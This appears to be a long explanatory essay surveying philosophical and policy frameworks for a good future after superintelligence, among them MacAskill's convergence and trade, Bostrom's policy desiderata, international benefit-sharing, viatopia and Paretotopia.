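They try several methods on a choice between two policies. The cautious policy gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with 5% each for eutopia and extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious policy is much better under some methods, the two are nearly equal under one, and the ambitious policy is clearly better under another. A government deciding whether to risk a race for superintelligence faces a roughly similar choice.

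### Convergence and trade

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people in the future will aim at the best outcome as engineers aim at flight.

People might reach a future close to the best achievable one by all coming to hold the right moral views and wanting to act on them. If this convergence were reliable, it would not matter much who was in charge, because even a global dictator would eventually adopt those views and act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their early readers believed this.

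Today's moral agreement and past moral progress do not show that people's values will converge. People with very different values agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could become large as they reflect more. Past moral progress is weak evidence because people raised with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Much of that progress also depended on oppressed groups organising to demand it, which animals such as chickens cannot do.

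Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, but politicians today tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, and citizens may do the same with AI. Great wealth might make people generous once they had satisfied their own wants. But MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

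Their main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so alien that most people would ignore it or avoid learning it. If there are not, people start with different preferences and reflect on them in different ways, and nothing makes them reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

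MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. If most people want common-sense utopia and a minority wants to maximise total wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also combine their aims. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might together create beings that have both.

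Bargaining works best when the groups want different things. If two groups each want to use all the matter in the universe in their own exact way, neither gains much by bargaining. Groups with similar aims can be the worst placed to bargain. For example, two religions that each want to fill the cosmos with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

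Bargaining also makes threats possible. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob ends up with a worse world than if Alice had never been involved. If bad things matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value that trade creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not studied threats closely and that little public work exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them.

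Concentrated power closes off this route in a simpler way. When only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values, and people outside that group who do may have nothing to bargain with. Voting does not guarantee a good result either, since a majority could ban something it cares little about, even if a minority values it above everything else.

In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated F at below 1%. He raised his estimate to close to 10% because of the case for convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures are judgements rather than the results of a calculation.

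### Negative futures, linked factors and doubtful methods

Every factor in the toy model lies between 0 and 1, so the model cannot represent a future worse than extinction. Including such futures can change the conclusion. Suppose survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −1. F is then 0.08. If the bad future is worth −2 instead, F becomes −0.02, and preventing extinction makes the expected outcome worse.

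A commenter, JackM, argued on this basis that improving the future is a more dependable aim than surviving to see it. Ben West replied in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that it is hard to find any action that dependably creates flourishing, and that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most dependable options. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to question Moorhouse about the series. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse agreed that the series does not discuss negative futures. He said this was to keep the argument focused, and did not claim that such futures were unlikely. MacAskill gives bad things four to ten times the weight of good ones, but expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to do good. If he is wrong about how often people create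 bad things, the case for improving the future could become stronger, but the 36-to-1 comparison would no longer describe it.

Carl Shulman made a different objection in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. If value depends on many fragile factors, fixing one still leaves the others broken. Going from a ten-billionth of the best achievable value to a billionth is a tenfold improvement but still almost nothing. Shulman would rather protect worlds that are already likely to get most things right, for example by preventing an erratic permanent dictatorship. MacAskill answered that this depends on the number of factors. In the toy model, perfecting one factor always doubles the expected value. With five factors, that raises it from 1/32 to 1/16, which is worth having, but with a hundred the result is still practically zero.

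The factors may not be independent either. A society that thinks carefully about population ethics will probably also think carefully about animals and space. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, even though each factor would still average one half. Weaker correlation would also raise F above the toy model's estimate. It would also strengthen the case for improving how people reason and decide in general, rather than campaigning on single issues.

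MacAskill thinks the weakest point is tractability, meaning how much good any effort would do. In his example, a percentage point of F is worth 0.008 and a percentage point of S is worth 0.001, so work on survival is the better choice if the same effort raises S by more than eight times as many points as it would raise F. That could easily be so, because researchers can test whether a safety technique works on today's AI, but nobody can check whether a new institution has raised the value of the next billion years. MacAskill replies that work on AI safety looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical once people tried. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he lists many possible projects and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

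### Autocracy, hegemony and the race

If S is 0.8 and F is 0.10, a country whose leadership would raise F to 0.11 could make catastrophe seven percentage points more likely and still leave the expected value slightly higher. Nobody can estimate F that precisely, and MacAskill's own estimate has moved by more than 0.01. But a government that felt sure its values were a little better than its rival's could use this reasoning to excuse a very dangerous race.

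MacAskill wants to keep many possible futures open, so he treats autocracy as a central danger. He wants to stop democracies from becoming autocratic, for instance by requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to give people under existing autocracies communication tools that are hard to censor. He also wants to prevent autocracies from dominating the world after advanced AI arrives. Democracies could speed up their AI development by removing needless regulation while keeping safety rules, or slow autocracies down with export controls and better protection against theft. He also suggests arguing against American companies building huge data centres in autocratic countries.

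Other measures on MacAskill's list are meant to make the race less intense. The United States could sign treaties with China and others, and make credible promises to share the benefits of AI and respect other countries' sovereignty. But a rival may take export controls as proof that these promises are worthless. MacAskill concedes that some of his proposals could intensify an arms race.

He does not want any single country to dominate, not even a democracy, because a democracy could well turn autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labour. He would prefer that an international project build superintelligence, even one limited to the United States and a few allies, or that a leading country share power widely within its borders. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already supply essential parts of the chip industry, and he suggests that democratic allies strengthen this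 position to gain bargaining power.

This follows whether or not American values are right, because MacAskill and Moorhouse place hope in trade, which needs many parties with different values. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and they warn Westerners not to treat the success of Western values as evidence that those values are correct.

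Other parts of the series point toward concentrated power. If the factors of value multiply, a single decision-maker who gets them all right could produce a great deal of value, and having one person decide them all can raise expected value even if that person is worse than average. In the five-factor model, a ruler whose score on every issue is a fifth lower, but always the same across issues, gives an expected value of 0.055, against 0.031 for independent decisions. One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objected that competition between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, so a world under one ruler might be safer but flourish less. MacAskill replied that this record may not carry over to a world with advanced AI. He added that, if value is linear in resources, a real chance of a near-best outcome under an autocrat beyond the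 solar system is better than a guarantee of a merely decent one. He said he was "really torn" about centralisation, but he leans toward spreading power out.

MacAskill's proposed bargain between the United States and China also depends on what each side values. If the United States promised to share power and wealth and to protect Chinese sovereignty, and China could verify that it was keeping those promises, China might let the United States manage the most dangerous period of AI development alone. MacAskill argues that the United States should want this too, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous amount of resources is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of them. A risk-averse government would agree. A leader who valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would be indifferent between the two, and would accept the deal only to avoid the risks of the race.

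## Judging outcomes by safety, distribution and continuity together

Maxipok and MacAskill's scale both depend on a view about what has value, and governments are unlikely to agree on one. Bostrom and colleagues therefore address their advice to people who disagree about values, and ask how superintelligence should change the priorities each person already has.

### An arrow for every view

They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a moral or political position, and the arrow shows which way someone who holds it should move. Let X be the emphasis a person now gives to some aim, such as economic equality, and Y the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. In those circumstances, the person should give the aim an emphasis of

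f_Y(X)

In the simplest case, superintelligence would lead every ideology to raise its rating of equality by the same amount. If a libertarian rates equality at 1 out of 10 and a socialist rates it at 6, they might move to 3 and 8. They would still disagree about equality, but they could agree that it had become more important. Superintelligence might also change which kinds of inequality matter. This approach is useful only if such patterns hold across ideologies, so that each one doesn't need separate advice.

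Bostrom and colleagues leave out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. Suppose superintelligence gave the United States and China each more reason to attack the other. The general advice would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which neither country would welcome as a rule for both. It makes sense to leave this out of advice addressed to everyone, but a government deciding alone may still find its own reason to attack persuasive, so the approach omits some of the motives that drive a race.

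The result is a list of twelve desiderata, or desirable features of policy, under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process.

### Efficiency

Efficiency here means not wasting possible gains, whoever receives them. One efficiency goal is "expeditious progress", meaning that civilisation should eventually get the benefits of superintelligence, preferably soon enough for people alive today to enjoy them. Someone who follows maxipok hardly cares about a delay of ten years. But superintelligence might lead to a cure for ageing, so someone who cares mostly about their own survival, or their parents', might care about those ten years more than anything else.

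"AI safety" requires methods of controlling superintelligent systems that do not cost too much or slow the systems down too much, and conditions in which developers use those methods. "Non-turbulence" means avoiding losses from chaos and conflict. Fast technological change could make international agreements useless before countries can negotiate new ones, which usually takes years or decades.

"Conditional stabilisation" is more drastic. Superintelligence might make it possible to invent a cheap weapon that almost anyone could build and that could destroy humanity. If so, someone would need the power to stop people from building it. That might take intensive global surveillance, suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can defeat any threat to its rule.

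### Compensation, insurance and cheap generosity

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds superintelligence and it kills everyone, it will kill her too. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she get a share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially where nobody could compensate them after the harm.

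Someone killed by transformative AI can't be compensated, so any compensation for bearing that risk has to come in the outcomes where she survives. If her risk of dying is 5%, she breaks even on average only if her gain in the other 95% of cases is worth at least a nineteenth of what she would lose by dying (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The same reasoning applies across rival countries, so an American project would owe compensation to people in China, and a Chinese project would owe it to Americans. Compensating people would still not give them a say in whether to take the risk.

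Others think that everyone has a claim to the gains even if AI is perfectly safe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), who both work at Google DeepMind, give five arguments for this in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. People have rights to basic goods that technology can provide. Developers can often do enormous good at small cost. Nobody deserves to be poor because of where they were born. Inventors build on inherited knowledge and on the present work of miners, teachers and taxpayers around the world. The rules of the world economy are unjust in ways that technology could help correct. The paper lists the imposition of risk as a further reason.

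These arguments support different amounts of sharing. The argument from basic rights no longer supports further sharing once people have enough food, medicine and schooling, whereas the argument from contributions to knowledge does not depend on need. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, but reject the claim that they may keep all the benefits, as the Chamberlen family of London did by keeping their invention, the obstetric forceps, secret for more than three generations.

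Rivals also have a selfish reason to agree to share while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Most people value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so they should want insurance against losing. Suppose two rivals have an even chance of winning a prize of 100, the loser gets nothing, and each values any amount at its square root. Competing for the whole prize is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each, while agreeing to split it evenly is worth √50, or about 7.1. A rival with a 60% chance of winning should still accept the even split, but one with more than a 71% chance should refuse. The agreement is therefore easier to reach before anyone has a clear lead.

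Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This preference is a reason to guarantee everyone some rights, though people who seek high office may be more willing to take that gamble.

A much richer world could also give everyone a good income using a small share of its output. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving all 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year. This would cost about $300 trillion a year, more than twice world output in 2017, even after adjusting for local prices. The economy would have to become 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings, for that cost to fall to 5% of world output. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about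 two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after machines reach human-level intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month.

A single country could become so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everybody in the world an excellent life. Whether it gave 0.1% or nothing would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call the goal of securing at least this small share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. Suppose that on one path such a country is equally likely to donate 10% of its output or nothing, while on another it is certain to donate 0.1%. Average giving is fifty times higher on the first path, but only the second ensures that nobody stays poor.

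Epsilon-magnanimity covers more than aid. A planner who cares only slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor country because it makes meat cheaper, but would discourage it in a rich enough one. A rich enough country could also support any other aim that needs only limited resources and that nobody opposes for reasons other than cost.

This could happen because many groups with different values each hold some influence, or because one very powerful actor is slightly generous. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) was unwilling to give the universe to a company's chief executive or a president and "hope he leaves everyone else some scraps". Bostrom also has doubts about relying on generosity. Generous people may behave differently after such a profound change. Some people want rank or influence, which a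 rich donor cannot supply to everyone. A distant prospect of charity may not reassure a rival enough to stop it from taking desperate measures beforehand.

### Continuity

The remaining desideratum under allocation is continuity. It aims to keep enough order and institutional stability for people to make and rely on deals such as the insurance agreement, and to prevent more concentration and permutation than necessary. Concentration means income or influence becomes more unequally distributed. Permutation means future wealth and power depend less on who has them now.

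Suppose countries A, B and C hold all the world's wealth. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally that wealth is distributed. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one owner has everything.

| | A | B | C | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |
| After concentration | 90 | 7 | 3 | 0.58 |
| After permutation | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.20 |

Concentration gives A nearly everything without changing the ranking. Permutation moves A from the top to the bottom while inequality stays the same, and the correlation between old and new wealth falls from 1 to −0.5.

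Superintelligence could concentrate wealth and power and change who holds them. Machines that replace workers would shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) names the owners of AI laboratories and data centres as likely winners if governments do not redistribute. Whoever builds superintelligence first may gain a decisive strategic advantage. Automated police could let a regime take more of its country's output without public support. Rapid change could also ruin established companies and reward lucky bets. Bostrom and colleagues think extreme versions of these changes are more likely with superintelligence than without it, though they do not predict any of them.

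They also distinguish two kinds of permutation. One is like a lottery in which richer players hold more tickets, so that everyone's average result equals what they started with. Investors can partly protect themselves by diversifying, unless change is too fast or governments stop honouring contracts. The other is like drawing a name from an urn and taking over that person's wealth. In the three-country example, each country would then get 33.3 on average, which means an average loss of 16.7 for A and an average gain of 13.3 for C.

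A country at the bottom might therefore welcome the urn. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not a few poor people swapping places with the rich. That is probably true of most voters, but it gives a government that simply wants its country to rise no reason to reject the urn. Bostrom and colleagues recommend continuity only to people who dislike such shifts, on principle or because they expect to lose, and a country that expects to win the race has less reason to want continuity.

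### Population and process

The desiderata for population mostly concern digital minds. "Mind crime prevention" means avoiding mistreating digital minds that can feel. Developers might mistreat them without noticing, since a digital mind can run inside a processor and may have no face or voice to show distress. Training an AI system can also involve creating and discarding large numbers of agents, and nobody knows how sophisticated these agents can become before some of them have feelings that matter morally.

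"Population policy" is included because software can copy itself. If digital minds had equal votes, anyone who could afford to make a million copies of a supporter could win an election. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let money buy political power. Bostrom and colleagues mention dividing a parent's vote among its descendants, so that each family keeps the same total influence. Uncontrolled copying could also drive wages down to the minimum each worker needed to keep running.

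The desiderata for process concern how people make decisions during the transition. Under them, decision-makers should understand the technology, be able to reason from first principles, and be wise enough to get the most important things roughly right. They should also be able either to make quick decisions that take effect worldwide or to slow AI down until slower institutions can cope. Finally, they should be able to adapt, because rules that work well today may stop working. For instance, people usually treat a deal as fair if both sides agreed to it freely. An AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would make such agreement nearly meaningless, unless the other side had an equally good AI adviser. The same would be true of a treaty between a country with such a system and one without.

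### Conflicts under rivalry

A developer with no rivals could decide how much speed to give up for safety, but in a race each developer also has to consider how fast the others are going. If one country spends six months testing its systems, the whole world is safer, but only that country falls six months behind. Bostrom and colleagues expect racing developers to spend less on safety research, accept fewer delays, and avoid control methods that make their systems less capable. Digital minds could suffer from the same pressure, because a country that protected digital workers would have higher costs than one that exploited them. The ability to slow AI down, itself a desideratum, could ease these conflicts, but only if rivals slow down together.

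Conditional stabilisation conflicts more directly with continuity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, if the risk of a catastrophic failure to coordinate rises, it may be worth preferring paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, for use only if necessary. But that actor would have to acquire its power before anyone knew whether it would be needed, and might well decide for itself whether there was an emergency. A government with enough power to shut down every dangerous laboratory could also use that power against its political opponents.

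According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a single international project would be more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly, which could leave more time to deal with misaligned AI. But it would also be more centralised, which could lead to abuse of power and less innovation.

Bostrom's 2025 paper describes a way to divide the power to shut down AI data centres in the United States among a group of countries. Each country would hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of the group kept sending approval. Any two-thirds of the group could shut them down, but no country could do so alone. Bostrom proposes this mainly to stop the US government from seizing a company that foreigners had invested in. It would work only if the United States could not remove the mechanism, and it would give foreign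 governments a veto that the United States has little reason to grant while it is ahead.

### Sharing gains between countries

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. In a talk on the project, O'Keefe traced the idea to Bostrom's "common good principle", that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. As in the insurance example, timing matters because a company gives up little by making the promise while it is unlikely to earn such profits, but would find the same promise very expensive once those profits were assured.

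*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares three things countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and the money AI earns. Sharing chips and data could let poorer countries shape the technology themselves, but it might also spread dangerous capabilities. Sharing money carries less of that risk but leaves recipients dependent on systems other countries control.

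Sharing might also make AI safer, because leading countries could offer benefits to those that follow safety rules. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could use the same offer to coerce a weaker one. They note that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly. Several leading AI models are already available in most countries, but according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, two billion people still have no internet access. They also cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that automation could reverse developing countries' gains from trade over the past half century.

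Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) add in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who gets the benefits of AI. Export controls on chips are an example.

In 2025 Bostrom proposed letting people and governments everywhere, including China's, buy shares in the companies that build artificial general intelligence. If the United States nationalised AI development instead, 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. Bostrom calculates that ownership would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes. He compares this with about 0.89 for global wealth today, though share ownership is probably somewhat more unequal. He hopes a rival with a large investment in American companies would feel less need to race them, but he concedes that this would not currently persuade any rival to give up its own programme.

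On this scale, open investment is only slightly less unequal than nationalisation. Open investment would also largely reproduce the present distribution of wealth, because people can buy shares only with money they already have. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence but argues that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. Governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf.

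In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in October that Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. The company had not decided who would benefit, though it ruled out lobbying and political donations. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. At that price, the stake would be worth about $50 billion, or roughly $6 for each person on Earth. It would be worth far more if the company ever earned profits on the scale that O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

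Other proposals would share the gains within one country. OpenAI suggested giving between 1% and 5% of its equity to a fund for American citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Hale (2026) reported in *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the AI companies. These plans could greatly reduce inequality in the United States but would do nothing for the girl in Azerbaijan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global AI fund, which could in principle reach her.

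Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may also be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of a company would gain from its success and might hesitate to slow it down. A fund meant to spread the benefits of AI could therefore weaken the case for safety rules.

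### Directions without weights

Bostrom and colleagues do not weight their desiderata or claim that the list is complete. This makes the list easier for people with different views to accept, but it leaves many choices undecided. Suppose a single international project scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for spreading power, while competing national projects score 0.6 on both. Someone who gives safety a weight of 2 and spreading power a weight of 1 prefers the single project, by 2.0 to 1.8. Superintelligence then gives that person reason to increase both weights. If they rise to 6 and 2, the single project still wins, by 5.8 to 4.8. If they rise to 3 and 4, the competing projects win, by 4.2 to 3.5. Both changes are consistent with the desiderata, so a government could accept all twelve and still defend either choice.

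Advice that gives a direction without weighing the criteria against each other is more useful when one option is better on every criterion, or when a policy ignores one entirely. For example, a plan that offers foreigners no share of the gains fails on universal benefit, however much weight that criterion deserves. Economists who rank outcomes with a welfare function have to choose explicit weights, which makes their answers more definite and easier to dispute.

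Continuity also starts from the present distribution of wealth and power, which may be unjust. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that hunger affects 650 million people and stunted growth affects 150 million children. They partly blame trade rules that protect industries in rich countries and international rules that let political elites sell off their countries' natural resources. They also mention historical wrongs as a possible reason to share technology. A country that became poor through such wrongs could regard a permutation that raised its rank as a correction.

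Under the definitions of concentration and permutation, though, continuity allows much redistribution. If A, B and C went from 50, 30 and 20 to 35, 33 and 32, inequality would almost disappear, and the correlation between old and new wealth would still be 1. Redistribution is harder to reconcile with continuity's other aim, preserving order and existing institutions. These include the property rights and trade rules that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want to change, and the people who benefit from them would have to agree to the changes. Universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity would give everyone a minimum, perhaps a generous one, but a person with $40,000 a year in a world run by trillionaires would be comfortable and have almost no influence over what happened next.

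## The view that a good outcome keeps choices open

Some writers judge a future by whether the people living in it can still change it, and say little about what it should finally look like. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a June 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as aiming for a "generator", a process likely to produce good results, and contrasts it with aiming for a "destination". One destination is a "cosmic bargain", in which humanity accepts a fixed share of the universe from AI systems strong enough to take all of it. The bargain deliberately closes off other futures to secure an acceptable one, but people who favour a generator think closing them off is what makes an outcome bad.

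### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill calls a society well placed to find its own way a viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A teenager with no idea what career to choose can still see that a good education will help, and MacAskill thinks societies can make similar choices. Utopias from Plato's *Republic* onward mostly look dreadful to later readers, so he does not want anyone to build one now. But he also thinks fixing the most urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because a government cannot use that approach to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

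The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that people want whatever their other goals, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests equivalents for whole societies, including wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time.

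In a note, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society with an expected value of at least 0.5 on Forethought's scale, which runs from extinction (0) to a best feasible future (1). The world in his earlier example scored 0.08. This test does not require a society to keep its options open. A dictator certain to lock in a future worth 0.6 would rule a viatopia. A free and thoughtful society with a 40% chance of a best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, would not qualify, because its expected value is only 0.4. People who think that a seizure of power spoils whatever follows can avoid calling the dictatorship a viatopia, because MacAskill counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome. Everyone else needs a reason to expect open societies to do better.

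The usual reason for keeping choices open is moral uncertainty. Suppose a government must choose between two ways of using the resources of space, one worth 1 and the other 0.1, and has no idea which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.55. If reflection would raise its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 80%, choosing later is worth 0.82, so the government should wait unless the risk of losing everything in the meantime is above 33%. If reflection would raise its chance only to 55%, choosing later is worth 0.595, and the government should not wait if the risk is above 8%. The argument therefore depends on how much people would learn, which nobody knows.

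The long reflection, an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Toby Ord, is one version of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. A million years would be only 0.1% of a billion-year future. MacAskill now thinks the reflection might be quick, because superintelligence could do a huge amount of thinking in a short time.

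The larger drawback of a long reflection is that every capable state has to hold back, and each needs some way to check that the others are doing so. If the United States and China spend a century debating while some third country or company sends probes to claim other star systems, the debate may settle nothing. The survey points out that the proposal is also circular, because making the world safe enough for a long reflection would probably take large, irreversible decisions about world government, space and AI, which are the decisions the reflection is supposed to examine.

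Hanson considers the idea "spectacularly bad". In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of his post, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes this to a difference in values. Hanson has no strong interest in making the distant future good by present standards, so to him the pause has side effects and little benefit.

MacAskill suggested a more modest first step in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Governments would define a red line for the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel of scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio might decide when AI had crossed it. Countries would then hold a convention to work out what should happen over the following year or years. This would require much less of rival states than centuries of restraint, although they would still have to stop and talk when a lead was most valuable.

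### Liberal pluralism and the right to leave

Liberal pluralists think that nobody may impose a utopia on anyone else. This applies to an elected majority as much as to a dictator, and it would apply to a superintelligence that was confident it had found the correct values. A liberal pluralist may want to keep options open permanently, whereas in a viatopia open options are a means of finding the best future, and people might eventually give them up.

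Robert Nozick described a "meta-utopia" of many communities, each pursuing its own idea of the good life, that their members could freely leave. MacAskill once proposed something similar, in the hope that people's free choices would let the best societies win out over time. Liberal pluralists could accept that result if people had freely chosen it, but not if one society had displaced the others through economic pressure.

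This view relies mainly on the right to leave. A community whose members can leave has to treat them tolerably, and nobody needs to settle whose values are correct. But the right is of little use without somewhere to go and a way to get there. A digital mind may run on hardware that belongs to someone else, who could pause it or refuse to transfer it. The survey adds that designers could create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. Preventing this would mean regulating which kinds of minds anyone may create. Distance is also a problem, since people who set out for another star may find on arrival that the society they chose no longer exists.

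Someone also has to enforce the right. The enforcer must be strong enough to overrule the most powerful community, and no community can be free to leave the enforcer's authority, or people would lose the right where they most needed it. Within a country, liberals give this job to the state. No such authority exists above the United States and China, and to create one they would have to let it overrule them. Without one, each country might still shelter people who fled the other, but that would protect them only while neither country had a decisive strategic advantage.

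The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as a violation. Liberals already disagree about when to intervene in a religious community that controls its children's education. Washington might describe helping people leave China as protecting exit rights, while Beijing might describe it as domination.

The survey's author still prefers this vision to the others, because going too slowly would only cause delay, while spreading the wrong values across the universe could not be undone. This preference depends on whether technology will favour defence. If attack becomes much easier than defence, many independent communities could not stay safe for long. The author concedes that centralised power might then be inevitable.

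### Paretotopia

Rivals might also leave one another alone out of self-interest. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler used "Paretotopia" for futures in which AI has expanded resources so much that every party gains enormously. He argued that a secure share of such a future is worth more than an attempt to take all of it.

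Suppose two rival states each hold half of a world economy of size 1, and AI is about to make it 1,000. They can agree to split it, which gives each a certain 500, or they can fight over it, which gives each an even chance of ending up with 999 or with 1. Drexler assumes that every doubling of resources is worth as much as the last, so the value of an amount Q is its logarithm:

U = ln Q

The agreement is then worth ln 500, or about 6.2, and the gamble is worth ½ ln 999 + ½ ln 1, or about 3.5. A guaranteed 3% of the new economy would be as good as the gamble. A state should fight only if its chance of winning is above 90%.

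The agreement would lead by the same margin if the economy stayed at size 1 and the states gambled for the same proportions of it. Growth matters when a war could stop it, because both states then have more to lose. Suppose one state could try to seize 90% of the new economy instead of splitting it evenly, but the attempt might start a war that stopped the growth and left both with what they have today. If the economy were about to grow by half, the attempt would be worthwhile at any risk of war up to 59%. With thousandfold growth, the limit would fall to 8%. A war that also destroyed cities would lower both limits.

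A later article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes that the logarithm is only a rough guide. The logarithm gives the same value to doubling an income of $100,000 a year as to doubling one of $100 million, but most people would value the first far more. For them, the case for sharing is stronger than the formula implies.

The case fails for a state that values every unit of resources equally. To that state, the agreement and the gamble are both worth 500, so a 51% chance of winning is enough reason to fight. It would also accept a 44% risk of losing all the growth to seize 90% of the new economy. An altruist with a linear view of value would make the same calculation. The survey notes that even actors with unlimited aims have reason to trade while some resources are unclaimed, but eventually they will want the resources that others are living on.

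Rank is a different problem, because growth cannot create more of it. A state that cares only about being ahead of its rival, and counts a tie as halfway between winning and losing, should fight whenever it is more likely than not to win, regardless of the thousandfold expansion. A state that is ahead today would see an even split as a demotion. Drexler suggests that everyone could keep their relative position, so that billionaires build starships and the poor have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy the state in front, but not one that expects to overtake it. According to the article, the desire for power over others remains a problem however large the economy grows.

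Some people will also refuse an offer that makes them richer. Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* predicts that a party that receives only a tiny share of the gains will fight the outcome as unfair, even though the party is better off. A state that expects such a fight has a reason to strike first.

So Paretotopia requires rival governments to believe in the growth before it arrives, to want wealth more than rank, and to feel safe beside a neighbour that may be much richer. Drexler thinks purely defensive weapons could provide that safety. The first two requirements concern what governments believe and want, which better technology may not change.

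### Coherent extrapolated volition

Another proposal, from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and act on that. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box B helps him more. Yudkowsky's AI would reason this way about everyone alive, on much harder questions, and act where the results agreed.

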